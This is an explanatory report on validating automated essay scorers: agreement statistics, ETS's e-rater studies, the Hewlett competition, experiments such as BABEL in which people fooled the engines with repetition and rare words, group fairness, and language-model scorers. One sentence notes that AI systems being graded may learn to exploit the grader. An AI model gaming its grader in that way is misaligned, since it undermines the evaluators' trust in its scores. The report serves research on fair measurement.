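*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²]

In the table both averages are 2.1 and both standard deviations are 0.70, and the correlation is 0.39 / (0.70 × 0.70), or 0.80.

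Quadratic weighted kappa compares the disagreement in the table with the disagreement one would expect by chance. Each disagreement counts by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap:

κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the human scored *i* and the machine scored *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two scored independently, which is the row total times the column total, divided by 100. The table has 20 one-point disagreements and no larger ones, so the top sum is 20. Independent scoring would produce 50 one-point disagreements and 12 two-point ones, so the bottom sum is 50 + 4 × 12 = 98. Kappa is 1 − 20/98, or about 0.80. A machine that gave every essay a 2 would have a kappa of zero.

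The standardized mean difference is the average machine score minus the average human score, divided by a standard deviation, usually that of the human scores. It is zero here because the averages are equal.

Now suppose the machine becomes harsher and lowers every score by one point.

| Measure | Original scores | Every machine score one point lower |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 10% |
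| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Standardized mean difference | 0 | −1.43 |

The correlation doesn't change, because its formula uses only each score's distance from its own rater's average. Anyone who reported only the correlation would miss a change that ruined nearly every candidate's result. Kappa can detect a shift this large, but it is poor at detecting small ones. If the machine's average fell by 0.15 standard deviations, kappa would drop only from 0.80 to 0.79. This weakness matters for AI graders, since language models can be harsher or more lenient than humans while ranking answers in much the same order.

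### The Williamson criteria

The most widely used limits for these measures come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). Its guidelines are for machine scores that complement human scores in high-stakes tests, so meeting them was never meant to show that a machine could score alone. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) gives the limits as ETS applied them and the reasons for them.

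| Measure | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa and correlation with human scores | At least 0.70 | The machine should account for about half the variation in human scores |
| Loss compared with agreement between two humans | At most 0.10 | A machine could reach 0.70 and still be clearly worse than a second human |
| Standardized mean difference, all candidates | At most 0.15 either way | Machine scores should centre on the same point as human scores |
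| Standardized mean difference, each group of candidates | At most 0.10 either way | A stricter limit helps to reveal consistent differences between groups |

The 0.70 threshold comes from squaring the correlation between two sets of scores to get the share of variation they have in common, which at 0.70 is 49%, or about half. It is hard to see why half should be enough for an admission test, or why the threshold should be the same for every test. The calculation also assumes that a human's score contains no error. If two humans correlate at 0.90, a machine that correlates with one of them at 0.70 captures about 54% of the variation in the quality they are trying to judge. If the humans correlate at only 0.70, the same machine captures 70% of it. If they correlate at 0.50, even a perfect machine would barely pass, because it would correlate with either human at only about 0.71.

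Limiting the loss to 0.10 partly makes up for this, because the standard rises when the human raters are good. But on its own, this limit would let a machine pass even if it did almost as badly as careless raters, so the fixed minimum is still useful.

The limits on mean differences are easier to translate into passes and fails, although Wendler and Bridgeman don't do this calculation. If scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is at the average, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations moves about 6% of candidates across it. If the pass mark is 1.5 standard deviations below the average, a downward shift of the same size fails about another 2% of candidates. A test owner who knows the pass mark and how much harm a wrong decision would do can set a better limit than 0.15. For a licensing test, the limit might have to be much smaller.

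Good agreement also does not make a program valid, because it does not show what the program is measuring. Attali and Burstein point out that a program that scored essays only by length could agree with human raters almost as well as they agree with one another. In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) partly defend the use of length on the grounds that fluent writers tend to write more and fluency is part of writing ability, but they don't want longer essays to get higher scores automatically. Their free software, RSMTool, calculates how well each feature predicts human scores after removing the effect of length. It also computes the Williamson statistics, though they note that not every researcher accepts those criteria.

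For the same reason, the framework calls for evidence besides agreement. The developer compares the features the machine measures with the rubric, checks whether machine scores correlate with outside measures, such as university grades, as strongly as human scores do, and simulates how reported results would change if machine scores were used.

### Allowing for human error

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) examines a statistic that takes human error into account. It measures how well a machine predicts an essay's "true score", the average the essay would get from a very large number of raters. The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) is 1 minus the ratio of the machine's average squared error in predicting true scores to the variance of those scores. It equals 1 for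 perfect predictions and 0 for a machine that does no better than giving every essay the average score.

In the table of 100 essays, the average squared gap between the human and machine scores is 0.20, and the variance of the human scores is 0.49. If two human raters' scores would correlate at 0.80, a fifth of that variance, or 0.098, is rater error, and the other 0.392 is variance in true scores. Subtracting the rater error from the gap leaves 0.102 as the machine's error, so the PRMSE is 1 − 0.102/0.392, or 0.74. If the correlation would be 0.90, the PRMSE is only 0.66, because rater error accounts for less of the gap.

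Casabianca and colleagues found a test question on which the machine had a kappa of 0.86 and a standardized mean difference of 0.01, both excellent by the usual criteria, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. A test owner who looked only at the usual statistics would have accepted that machine. PRMSE has practical drawbacks, though. It requires paying two people to score at least a sample of the answers, and testing specialists had not agreed on a minimum acceptable value.

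### The GRE evaluation

Agreement also varies from prompt to prompt, as ETS found when it studied whether e-rater could replace one of the two human raters on the GRE. The test had issue prompts, which asked candidates for their own view on a topic, and argument prompts, which asked them to evaluate somebody else's reasoning. In *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) built several scoring models for each kind of prompt. They used more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007, each with two human scores, on 113 issue prompts and 139 argument prompts.

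On the issue essays, e-rater's correlation with a human rater was on average 0.06 higher than the correlation between two human raters. A machine can do this because it always gives the same essay the same score, so only one of the two scores being compared contains a human rater's random error.

Argument prompts also met the limits when the researchers pooled all the essays, but many failed when checked individually. With a generic model, 13 of the 139 prompts missed the 0.70 minimum, and on 17 the correlation between e-rater and human scores was more than 0.10 below that between two humans. The standardized mean difference exceeded 0.15 on 37 argument prompts, compared with four issue prompts. Across all argument essays the average difference was only 0.02, because prompts that e-rater scored too generously offset prompts that it scored too harshly. Candidates who got a harshly scored prompt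 would still, on average, receive lower scores from e-rater than from human raters.

With a separate constant for each prompt, the number of argument prompts that lost too much agreement fell from 17 to nine, but 11 still missed the 0.70 minimum. Ramineni and colleagues therefore recommended separate models for argument prompts, with their own weights and features for the vocabulary of each topic, and common weights with a separate constant for each prompt for issue prompts. Argument prompts probably needed more tailoring because the writer has to find particular flaws in the reasoning being evaluated, while most of e-rater's features measure how well someone writes on any topic.

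The evaluation also exposed a problem with one of e-rater's advisory flags, which withhold a machine score from unusual essays. This flag rejected essays of more than 800 words. Most of the essays it flagged had between 800 and 1,000 words, and many of those had earned the top human score, including 74% of the ones on argument prompts. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

e-rater did well enough overall to justify using it as a second rater, but its scores differed too much from human scores for some groups of candidates. ETS therefore used it only for check scores, and called in a second human when the two scores differed by more than half a point. It expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human reading, so the check would still save over half of the second readings. In a simulation, the checked scores were as closely related to candidates' other GRE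 scores and university grades as the old all-human scores were.

When ETS revised the GRE, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, tested the effect of a faulty check score by deliberately biasing the model to imitate training on a weaker group of candidates. The bias increased the need for extra human readings by 5% to 8%, but the final scores agreed better with all-human scoring, presumably because more essays had a second human reader. Bias in a check score therefore costs the test owner money, but if the machine score had counted toward the final score, the same bias would have affected candidates' results.

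### The Hewlett competition

ETS had evaluated its own product, but the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation paid for a broader comparison, a competition among nine scoring engines from testing companies and other developers. Mark Shermis, a dean at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner presented the results in April 2012. The comparison used 22,029 student essays from six American states, divided into eight sets with one prompt each. The developers trained their engines on 60% of the essays, and the test sets contained 4,343.

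Shermis and Hamner concluded that the engines could produce scores similar to human scores. The university claimed "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in its press release, and Inside Higher Ed ran the headline "A Win for the Robo-Readers". The claim was important because two groups of states were then planning new school tests and intended to use automated scoring.

Les Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to almost every part of the study. The table below draws on figures from his *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), a reprint of a 2013 article. The human figures compare two readers with each other. The engine figures compare the median engine with a reference score, which the states derived from their readers' scores in different ways.

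| Essay set | Reference score | Exact agreement: humans / engine | Weighted kappa: humans / engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both readers combined | 0.64 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.78 |
| 2, ideas and style | First reader only | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.70 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First reader only | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.76 / 0.66 |
| 3 | Higher of the two | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.72 |
| 4 | Higher of the two | 0.76 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.76 |
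| 5 | Higher of the two | 0.59 / 0.68 | 0.74 / 0.81 |
| 6 | Higher of the two | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
| 7 | Both readers combined | 0.28 / 0.12 | 0.72 / 0.77 |
| 8 | Both readers combined | 0.29 / 0.16 | 0.61 / 0.68 |

Perelman argues that much of this material was not essay writing. Answers in sets 3 to 7 averaged between about 99 and 173 words, the length of a paragraph. The rubrics for sets 3 to 6 rewarded understanding of a reading passage and gave no credit for writing ability. On set 6, for example, students had to list the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and Perelman thought a simple program could do well by looking for key phrases. The organisers had also removed all paragraph breaks, so no engine could use them to judge structure.

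Perelman's most serious objection is that the reference score favored the engines. On sets 3 to 6, which supplied 55% of the test essays, the reference was the higher of the two human scores whenever they differed. The engines could learn to score higher to match it, while the human readers didn't know that the higher score would be used. The average human score on these sets was 0.12 to 0.18 points below the average reference score, on scales with only four or five possible scores.

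Perelman is less critical of the sets that combined both readers' scores, but these gave the engines an advantage too. The average of two scores contains less random error than either score alone, so it is easier to predict. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of this advantage, assuming the two readers were equally reliable and their errors were independent. On sets 1, 7 and 8, the median engine correlated with the combined score at 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. Against a single reader, those figures would fall to about 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63. The two readers correlated with each other at 0.73, 0.72 and 0.61, so the engines' apparent lead disappears, but they still agree with a reader about as well as a second reader does.

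Differences in score scales make the comparison harder to interpret. Perelman cites research showing that quadratic weighted kappa tends to rise as a scale gets longer, so kappas for sets with four and 25 possible scores can't be fairly compared. Exact agreement tends to fall as a scale gets longer, which put the engines at a disadvantage. On set 1, each human chose among six scores, but an engine had to match a combined score with 11 possible values, so the humans' large lead in exact agreement on that set proves little.

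Only set 2 allowed a direct comparison between the engines and a human reader, because its reference was the first reader's score alone. The second reader's kappa was higher than every engine's for both ideas and grammar.

Perelman also criticizes Shermis and Hamner for describing engines as matching or exceeding humans without testing for statistical significance. Nine engines, nine sets of scores and five measures gave 405 results, so a few were bound to look impressive by chance. Shermis and Hamner did not mention that 28 of the engines' 81 kappas were below 0.70, compared with one of the nine human kappas.

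The organisers answered some of this criticism. Jaison Morgan, a manager of the project, told Perelman that the team had spent three months asking every state for long essays. He admitted that some answers were shorter than the team had wanted, but said the states classed them as essays. Shermis told a reporter in 2013 that he had run no statistical tests because major vendors had made that a condition of taking part, which his original paper had not disclosed. This explanation makes the study look worse, because the companies with the most to gain had limited the analysis.

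Perelman went too far in the other direction when he wrote that the data gave some support to the view that humans were more reliable than the machines. On three sets, after a rough correction, the engines were about as good as a second human. They were worse on set 2, and the results on the other four are hard to interpret because of the choice of reference score. The engines' overall performance was respectable for software but not good enough to justify the headlines.

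### Scores from language models

Generative language models can apply a rubric from instructions in plain English, but they have no short list of features for an expert to compare with that rubric. In 2025 Casabianca and other ETS researchers tried GPT-4 as a scorer of written answers, and compared the validity evidence that test owners should collect for human raters, feature-based engines and generative models. They concluded that generative models need the most evidence. Nobody can trace how such a model arrives at a score. It may also give the same answer different scores on different occasions, whereas e-rater's formula always produces the same score from the same text. Test owners who use a generative model therefore have to add a simple check, scoring the same answers repeatedly and measuring how much the results vary.

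Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, reused the publicly available Hewlett essays to test DistilBERT, a small language model that converts text into numbers for prediction rather than generating text. They wanted to measure reliability without relying on agreement with a human. For an ordinary test, specialists can check whether the questions give consistent results, but an essay has no separate questions. They proposed methods to deal with this and obtained reliabilities between 0.77 and 0.92. They also found evidence that the model's scores were valid.

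The fairness results were less reassuring because the relationship between human and AI scores differed by topic, so a student's result could depend on which topic the test set. ETS had found a similar problem with the GRE's argument prompts more than a decade earlier by checking each prompt separately.

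## Testing for gaming and for unequal errors between groups

An essay-scoring program can agree closely with human raters on average and still be easy to fool or unfair to some candidates. Agreement studies mostly use essays by people who were trying to write well, so they provide little evidence about how the program scores essays written to exploit it. They also tend to pool all candidates, so scores that are too high for one group can offset scores that are too low for another. To find these faults, a test owner has to invite people to try to fool the program, and has to compare its scores with human scores separately for each group. The owner also needs evidence from outside the test, because human raters can make some of the same mistakes as the program.

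### The "stumping e-rater" experiment

*Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how ETS had people try to fool e-rater before using it on the GRE. According to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman, 27 people took part, including students, linguistics professors and ETS writing specialists. ETS told them how e-rater worked, including the cue words it searched for, and gave them GRE prompts. For each prompt, ETS asked them to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and another that it would score too low, and to explain why. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer intended, scored the 63 essays on the usual six-point scale.

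The writers found it much easier to raise a score than to lower one. Of the 30 essays they expected e-rater to overrate, it overrated 26. Of the 24 they expected it to underrate, it underrated only ten. (They made no prediction for the other nine.)

| Gap between e-rater and the average human score | Overrated as predicted | Underrated as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point | 6 | 4 |
| 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
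| 2 points to just under 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 points or more | 3 | 0 |

The most successful trick was to write a few paragraphs and repeat them several times. Repeating a paragraph with a reworded first sentence, a few new key words and the other sentences in a different order also worked. Some writers rambled or used faulty logic, but included relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. An annotated bibliography in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, adds that some writers got a 6 from e-rater by using key phrases from the question and simply agreeing with a statement they were supposed to analyse. The essays that e-rater underrated had subtle transitions between ideas or many literary allusions.

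Human readers handled the trick essays much better than e-rater did. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) had found that on ordinary GRE essays, two humans came within a point of each other 99% of the time, and e-rater came within a point of a human 94% of the time. On the trick essays, those rates fell to 92% and 65%. Two humans' scores still correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only about 0.40.

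These figures describe a worst case, since few candidates know as much about e-rater as the writers did. They show how much a candidate could gain by cheating, but not how often real candidates will cheat. ETS responded with filters for essays that share little vocabulary with the prompt or keep repeating the same words.

### The BABEL generator

Defenders of machine scoring often said that expert writers could fool the programs but students could not. To test this, Perelman, the critic of the Hewlett competition, worked with three undergraduates in 2014 to build a computer program that was less intelligent than any student, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. It takes up to three keywords and produces an essay of plausible but meaningless sentences full of long, rare words, such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." E-rater gave the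 essay containing that sentence a 6, the top score.

Perelman's team built the BABEL essay generator in only four weeks, meeting once a week, according to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020). Its essays got high scores from all four scoring engines the team could access. To test e-rater, the team paid to use ETS's GRE practice website, where e-rater scores essays without a human. Perelman made some essays longer by mixing paragraphs from two BABEL essays on the same keywords. His web page *BABEL Generator* lists the length and score of each essay, and the 38 scored essays averaged 5.3 out of 6.

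| Length of BABEL essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 949 words | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950 to 999 words | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The site rejected one more essay because its 1,071 words exceeded the program's limit. The higher scores for longer essays are unsurprising, since e-rater measures development by length. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite research finding that content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variation in scores from Criterion, ETS's classroom version of e-rater.

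ETS repeated the test on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 prompts from three high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and its filters flagged none of them. A 2016 version with new features, including one for coherence, gave somewhat lower scores on three of the five kinds of task, but the scores were still much too high.

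Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to distinguish BABEL essays from real ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. On about 435,000 essays from real candidates, it flagged fewer than 100, and human raters had given all but one of those the lowest score or none at all. The classifier used the same features as e-rater. BABEL's vocabulary was so odd that its essays' values on one feature hardly overlapped with those of real essays. But e-rater's score is a weighted sum, so rarer words kept raising it, even when no real candidate wrote that way. A grader therefore needs a separate check on whether an answer resembles the ones its developers validated it on.

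Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that didn't exist, because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. He thinks the real danger is coaching that teaches students to pad their essays and memorise rare words. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write like BABEL, and that nonsense mixed with reasonable text would be harder to detect. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between every pair of content words in an essay. It separated BABEL essays from real ones fairly well on four of the tasks, but not on one that asked candidates to summarise two sources.

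### The defenders' replies when the machine scores alone

ETS never claimed that e-rater could not be fooled. Monaghan and Bridgeman concede that clever nonsense can fool such systems, but point out that this matters only if no human reads the essay. This was a good answer when the GRE used e-rater only as a check, because only the human scores counted. By 2020, however, ETS's website, as quoted by Perelman, told GRE candidates that their final score would be the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two closely agreed. A human would still catch gibberish under that rule, but a candidate who inflated e-rater's score slightly could keep half the gain. When the machine is the only rater, no human reads the essay, so even gibberish may go uncaught.

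Filters are still useful in that case, but much less so, because they normally send strange essays to a human. Without a human, the owner has to reject the essay or accept a score that is probably wrong. Rejection can be unfair to honest writers. The GRE evaluation found that e-rater's old length limit had flagged many essays that deserved the top score. Filters are also best at catching tricks that developers already know about. The filters that ETS added after its 2001 experiment did not stop BABEL in 2014.

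One reply is that writing long, fluent nonsense takes skill. Someone who can produce pages of grammatical prose in half an hour can probably write, even if the essay says little. Paul Deane, an ETS researcher, argued in 2013 that fluent writers have more attention to spare for reasoning and for their audience. There is also some evidence that superficial tricks do little to raise scores. In an experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays.

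But the argument depends on candidates composing the text themselves. A weak writer can memorise several fluent paragraphs and reproduce them in the exam. Perelman also objects that much of the research behind Deane's argument involved schoolchildren writing for 12 to 15 minutes, and that later studies mostly concerned handwriting and spelling. Outside a supervised exam, candidates can now get fluent text from a language model. In *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), ten language models wrote GRE essays, and the best two averaged 4.78 and 4.67. The argument therefore doesn't help someone grading AI systems, which are fluent whether or not their answers are any good and may learn to exploit the grader. Even for human candidates, the GRE is supposed to measure how well they examine claims and support ideas, which fluent nonsense doesn't show.

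### Evidence from outside the test

When a machine and a human agree about the same essay, they may both be rewarding something irrelevant, such as length. A student's coursework provides a better test because it is written on a different occasion, without the same topic or time limit, so a quirk of one exam essay is less likely to affect both the exam score and the coursework. If machine scores predict the quality of coursework as well as human scores do, the machine is probably measuring writing ability.

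Powers and colleagues made this comparison in 2000 with data from about 1,700 prospective graduate students at 26 American colleges. Each student wrote two GRE essays, handed in two pieces of coursework, and reported their grades and writing experience. The main analysis covered about 900 of them, who had written one issue essay and one argument essay. The table shows how well their GRE scores correlated with some of the outside measures.

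| Outside measure | One human | Two humans | e-rater | One human and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, scored by trained readers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Student's comparison of own writing with peers' | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Coursework, professors' grades | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Accomplishments, such as publishing an article | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

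All the correlations are low, partly because the outside measures are unreliable. The scores for the two pieces of coursework had a combined reliability of 0.57, which would limit even a perfect measure to a correlation of about 0.75. Comparing the columns is more informative. Squaring the correlations with coursework shows that e-rater's scores account for about 6% of the variation in coursework scores, and two humans' scores for about 14%. A test owner who knew only that e-rater's scores correlated with the humans' GRE scores at 0.74 would not have expected such a large gap.

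ETS emphasised that combining e-rater with one human did almost as well as using two humans. That is certainly true for course grades, but for coursework scored by trained readers, adding a second human raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.38, while adding e-rater raised it only to 0.33. NCTE quotes a journal version of the study, which called e-rater's scores "less valid than are those assigned by trained readers", assuming the outside measures were valid.

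E-rater was particularly poor at identifying the best writers. Of the students whose GRE essays got the highest marks from humans, 69% typically earned a 5 or 6 on their coursework, compared with only 29% of those who got the highest marks from e-rater. Even among students one level lower on e-rater's scale, the figure was 39%. The two top groups were small, about 40 and 20 students respectively, so their percentages are imprecise.

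The study used an early version of e-rater, trained on only 101 to 149 essays per prompt instead of the usual 250 or more, so a later version might do better. Monaghan and Bridgeman got a more favourable result, in which one human combined with e-rater predicted scores on other GRE essays better than two humans did. This was only partly an outside test, because those scores also came from human raters. If the raters gave too much credit for length, e-rater's tendency to reward length would have helped it predict their scores.

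Machine scores sometimes correlate better with outside measures than human scores do. Powers and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which students wrote essays on a subject and took a short-answer test of their understanding of it. Scores from a program that compared the meanings of texts had a correlation of 0.81 with the test, compared with 0.70 for human scores. That program was measuring knowledge of a subject, which may be easier for a machine than judging an argument.

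### Opposite errors that cancel out

Suppose 1,000 candidates take a test with a pass mark of 3.5. The candidates fall into two groups, and human scores average 3.5 in each. Within each group, human and machine scores both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the machine scores the larger group slightly lower than humans do and the smaller group higher.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
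|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Average human score | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average machine score | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Standardized mean difference | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Passes using human scores | 375 | 125 | 500 |
| Passes using machine scores | 345 | 155 | 500 |

The overall mean difference is zero and the pass rate hasn't changed, but 30 fewer people pass in Group A and 30 more in Group B. The other measures of agreement don't reveal this shift either. If human and machine scores correlate at 0.80 within each group, the correlation for everyone is 0.79, and so is the quadratic weighted kappa. The mean difference for each group does reveal the problem, because Group B's is three times the 0.10 limit that ETS used for groups.

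This calculation needs enough essays from each group. With a correlation of 0.80, the mean difference for 100 candidates has a margin of error of about 0.12 standard deviations. That is wider than the limit, so a small group can easily pass or fail the check by luck. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 600 candidates.

### Mainland China and African American candidates

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared e-rater's GRE essay scores with human scores by gender, ethnicity and country. The averages were almost identical for most groups, but e-rater gave candidates from mainland China much higher scores than human raters did, by 0.60 standard deviations on issue essays. If scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is at a group's average, an error that large would raise the group's pass rate from 50% to about 73%. The GRE has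 no pass mark, but universities compare applicants' scores, so averaging e-rater's scores with human ones would have given these candidates an unearned advantage. This result was one of ETS's main reasons for using e-rater only to check human scores.

Bridgeman and colleagues suggested that the cause might be coaching schools that have students memorise large chunks of text. Human raters may mark such text down if they recognise it as slightly off topic, while e-rater gives it a higher score for its good grammar and structure. If so, gaming partly explains the difference between groups, and a test owner might find evidence of gaming by comparing groups. *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources about a later study of GRE essays, gives a slightly different explanation, that human raters treated memorised text neutrally and e-rater may have overrated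 it.

Perelman proposes missed grammatical errors as another cause. Criterion finds only about 40% of errors with articles ("a" and "the") and about 25% of errors with prepositions, both typical mistakes for Mandarin speakers. But e-rater did not similarly overrate GRE essays from Taiwan, where Mandarin is also the main language, so missed errors can't easily explain the whole difference. A follow-up study, *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, 2014), suggests that several faults contribute. Compared with humans, e-rater is too lenient on grammatical errors, overvalues long essays and occasionally undervalues content.

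For African American candidates, e-rater's scores were lower than human scores. ETS's summary doesn't list this group among the notable exceptions, so the difference was presumably much smaller than for mainland China. Perelman points out that e-rater detects non-standard verb forms well, and that these are common in African American varieties of English. If this is the cause, e-rater's uneven detection of errors raised scores for candidates from mainland China and lowered them for African American candidates. Perelman also cites a study in which Criterion predicted course grades accurately for every group except African American students. Outside evidence therefore needs checking by group as well, since a good overall correlation can hide a poor one for a particular group.

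### Group differences in language models

A different scoring program can err in the opposite direction. According to The Hechinger Report, in 2024 two ETS researchers, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. They gave the model the same scoring guide human raters had used, but no sample essays. Its average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the human raters. The gap was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students but 1.1 for Asian Americans, who averaged 4.3 from the human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o.

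The researchers didn't know the reason. GPT-4o may have scored strong essays too low regardless of who wrote them. It gave only three 6s while the humans gave 732, and Asian American students had the highest average, so this would lower their scores the most. One could test this by comparing essays from different groups that had earned the same human score. If the extra penalty disappeared, the fault would be in how the model used the scale rather than in how it treated Asian Americans' writing. Students would lose marks unfairly in either case, but the remedy would be different.

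Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, made this kind of comparison with XLNet, an older language model that they trained on human scores. Their essays came from the same public collection as Johnson and Zhang's. On 10,356 test essays, the model agreed closely with human scorers overall, with a kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of −0.01. Among students with matching human scores, it scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys and white students 0.07 higher than Black students. The estimated gaps for English learners and poorer students were slightly larger, at 0.10, but not statistically significant. The model scored Asian American students 0.07 higher than matched white students, the opposite of GPT-4o's tendency. A fairness check on one model is therefore poor evidence about another, even on similar essays.

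These small gaps are hard to interpret because the human scores used for matching contain random error. If two students have the same human score, the one from the group with the higher average is probably a slightly better writer, so even a perfectly accurate machine would give that group slightly higher scores. Agreement between the raters of these essays was about 0.75, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.85 for two raters combined. If the two groups' averages differed by 0.4 standard deviations, a perfectly accurate machine would show a gap of 0.15 × 0.4, or 0.06, after matching. Gaps of 0.06 and 0.07 are therefore too small to prove that XLNet was unfair, though it may have been.

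More recently, Huang and Wilson (2025) compared ways of prompting language models in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* and found that well-designed prompts brought the models close to the performance of a traditional scoring program. Both kinds of system scored English learners differently from human raters. The traditional program had larger overall gaps, while the language models had subtler disparities that an owner could miss by checking only a group's average.

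### When the human scores are biased

All these comparisons treat human scores as correct. If raters undervalue students' essays in non-standard English, a machine trained on their scores may learn to do the same, and its standardized mean difference for those students will be close to zero. A fairer machine's scores would differ from the raters', so it would appear biased. Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that XLNet may have been fairer than the humans, even though it widened the gaps between groups. ETS noted in 2013 that researchers had published relatively little about what goes on in raters' minds, so nobody can assume that training raters carefully removes such bias.

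Outside measures can help if they aren't biased in the same way as the raters. Course grades may be, because professors also react to dialect and grammar. An owner could instead have several experts change the dialect of a sample of essays but not the argument, then give each version to different raters. If scores change with the dialect, and the rubric doesn't ask raters to judge it, the raters are biased. The machine can score both versions too, which tests it without using the human scores as a reference.

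Testing specialists also use a method called differential item functioning, which compares people from different groups who have the same ability. They estimate ability from questions they have good reason to consider unbiased, then look for a gap between the groups on the question under study. For essay scoring, this would show whether human raters, the machine or both scored equally able writers from different groups differently. Kwako and Ormerod could not use it because their dataset contained no such questions, and they knew of no public dataset that did.

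## Changing the test itself: adaptive testing

A human and a program can score the same essay, so a test owner can compare their scores directly. Adaptive testing makes comparison harder because candidates answer different questions, and someone who gets 24 out of 60 right may deserve a higher score than someone who gets 36. To justify such results, test owners needed a theory of how people and questions relate, and experiments to show that the new scores meant the same as the old ones. They also needed far more questions than some of them expected.

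### Putting people and questions on one scale

Testing specialists call a question an item, and item response theory describes how likely a person is to answer a particular item correctly. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, measures a person's ability (*θ*) and a question's difficulty (*b*) on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is:

*P* = 1 / [1 + exp(*b* − *θ*)]

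Here exp means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% for someone one unit more able and 88% for someone two units more able.

The test owner estimates each question's difficulty in advance by trying it on many people. For an experimental adaptive test in the early 1980s, the US military gave booklets of questions to more than 100,000 applicants and collected about 1,500 answers to each question, according to the Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006). The software can then find the ability that best explains a candidate's answers. In the one-parameter model, this is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number.

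Suppose one candidate correctly answers 36 of 60 questions with a difficulty of −0.5. The estimate is −0.5 + ln(36/24), or about −0.09. Another correctly answers only 24 of 60, but the questions have a difficulty of 0.5, so the estimate is higher, at 0.5 + ln(24/36), or about 0.09.

This reasoning assumes that the questions all measure the same ability, that any question the owner tried out on paper is equally difficult on screen, and that candidates have not seen the questions before. The military also used a more elaborate model with two extra numbers for each question, one for how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones and one to allow for lucky guesses.

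### Information and the standard error

A question gives the most information about a candidate's ability when the candidate is equally likely to get it right or wrong. In the one-parameter model, a question's information is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a correct answer, so the maximum is 0.25. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Sixty questions perfectly matched to the candidate give a total of 15 and a standard error of 0.26. Reaching the same precision with badly matched questions takes many more of them.

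| Gap between difficulty and ability | Information per question | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 64 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 77 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 143 |

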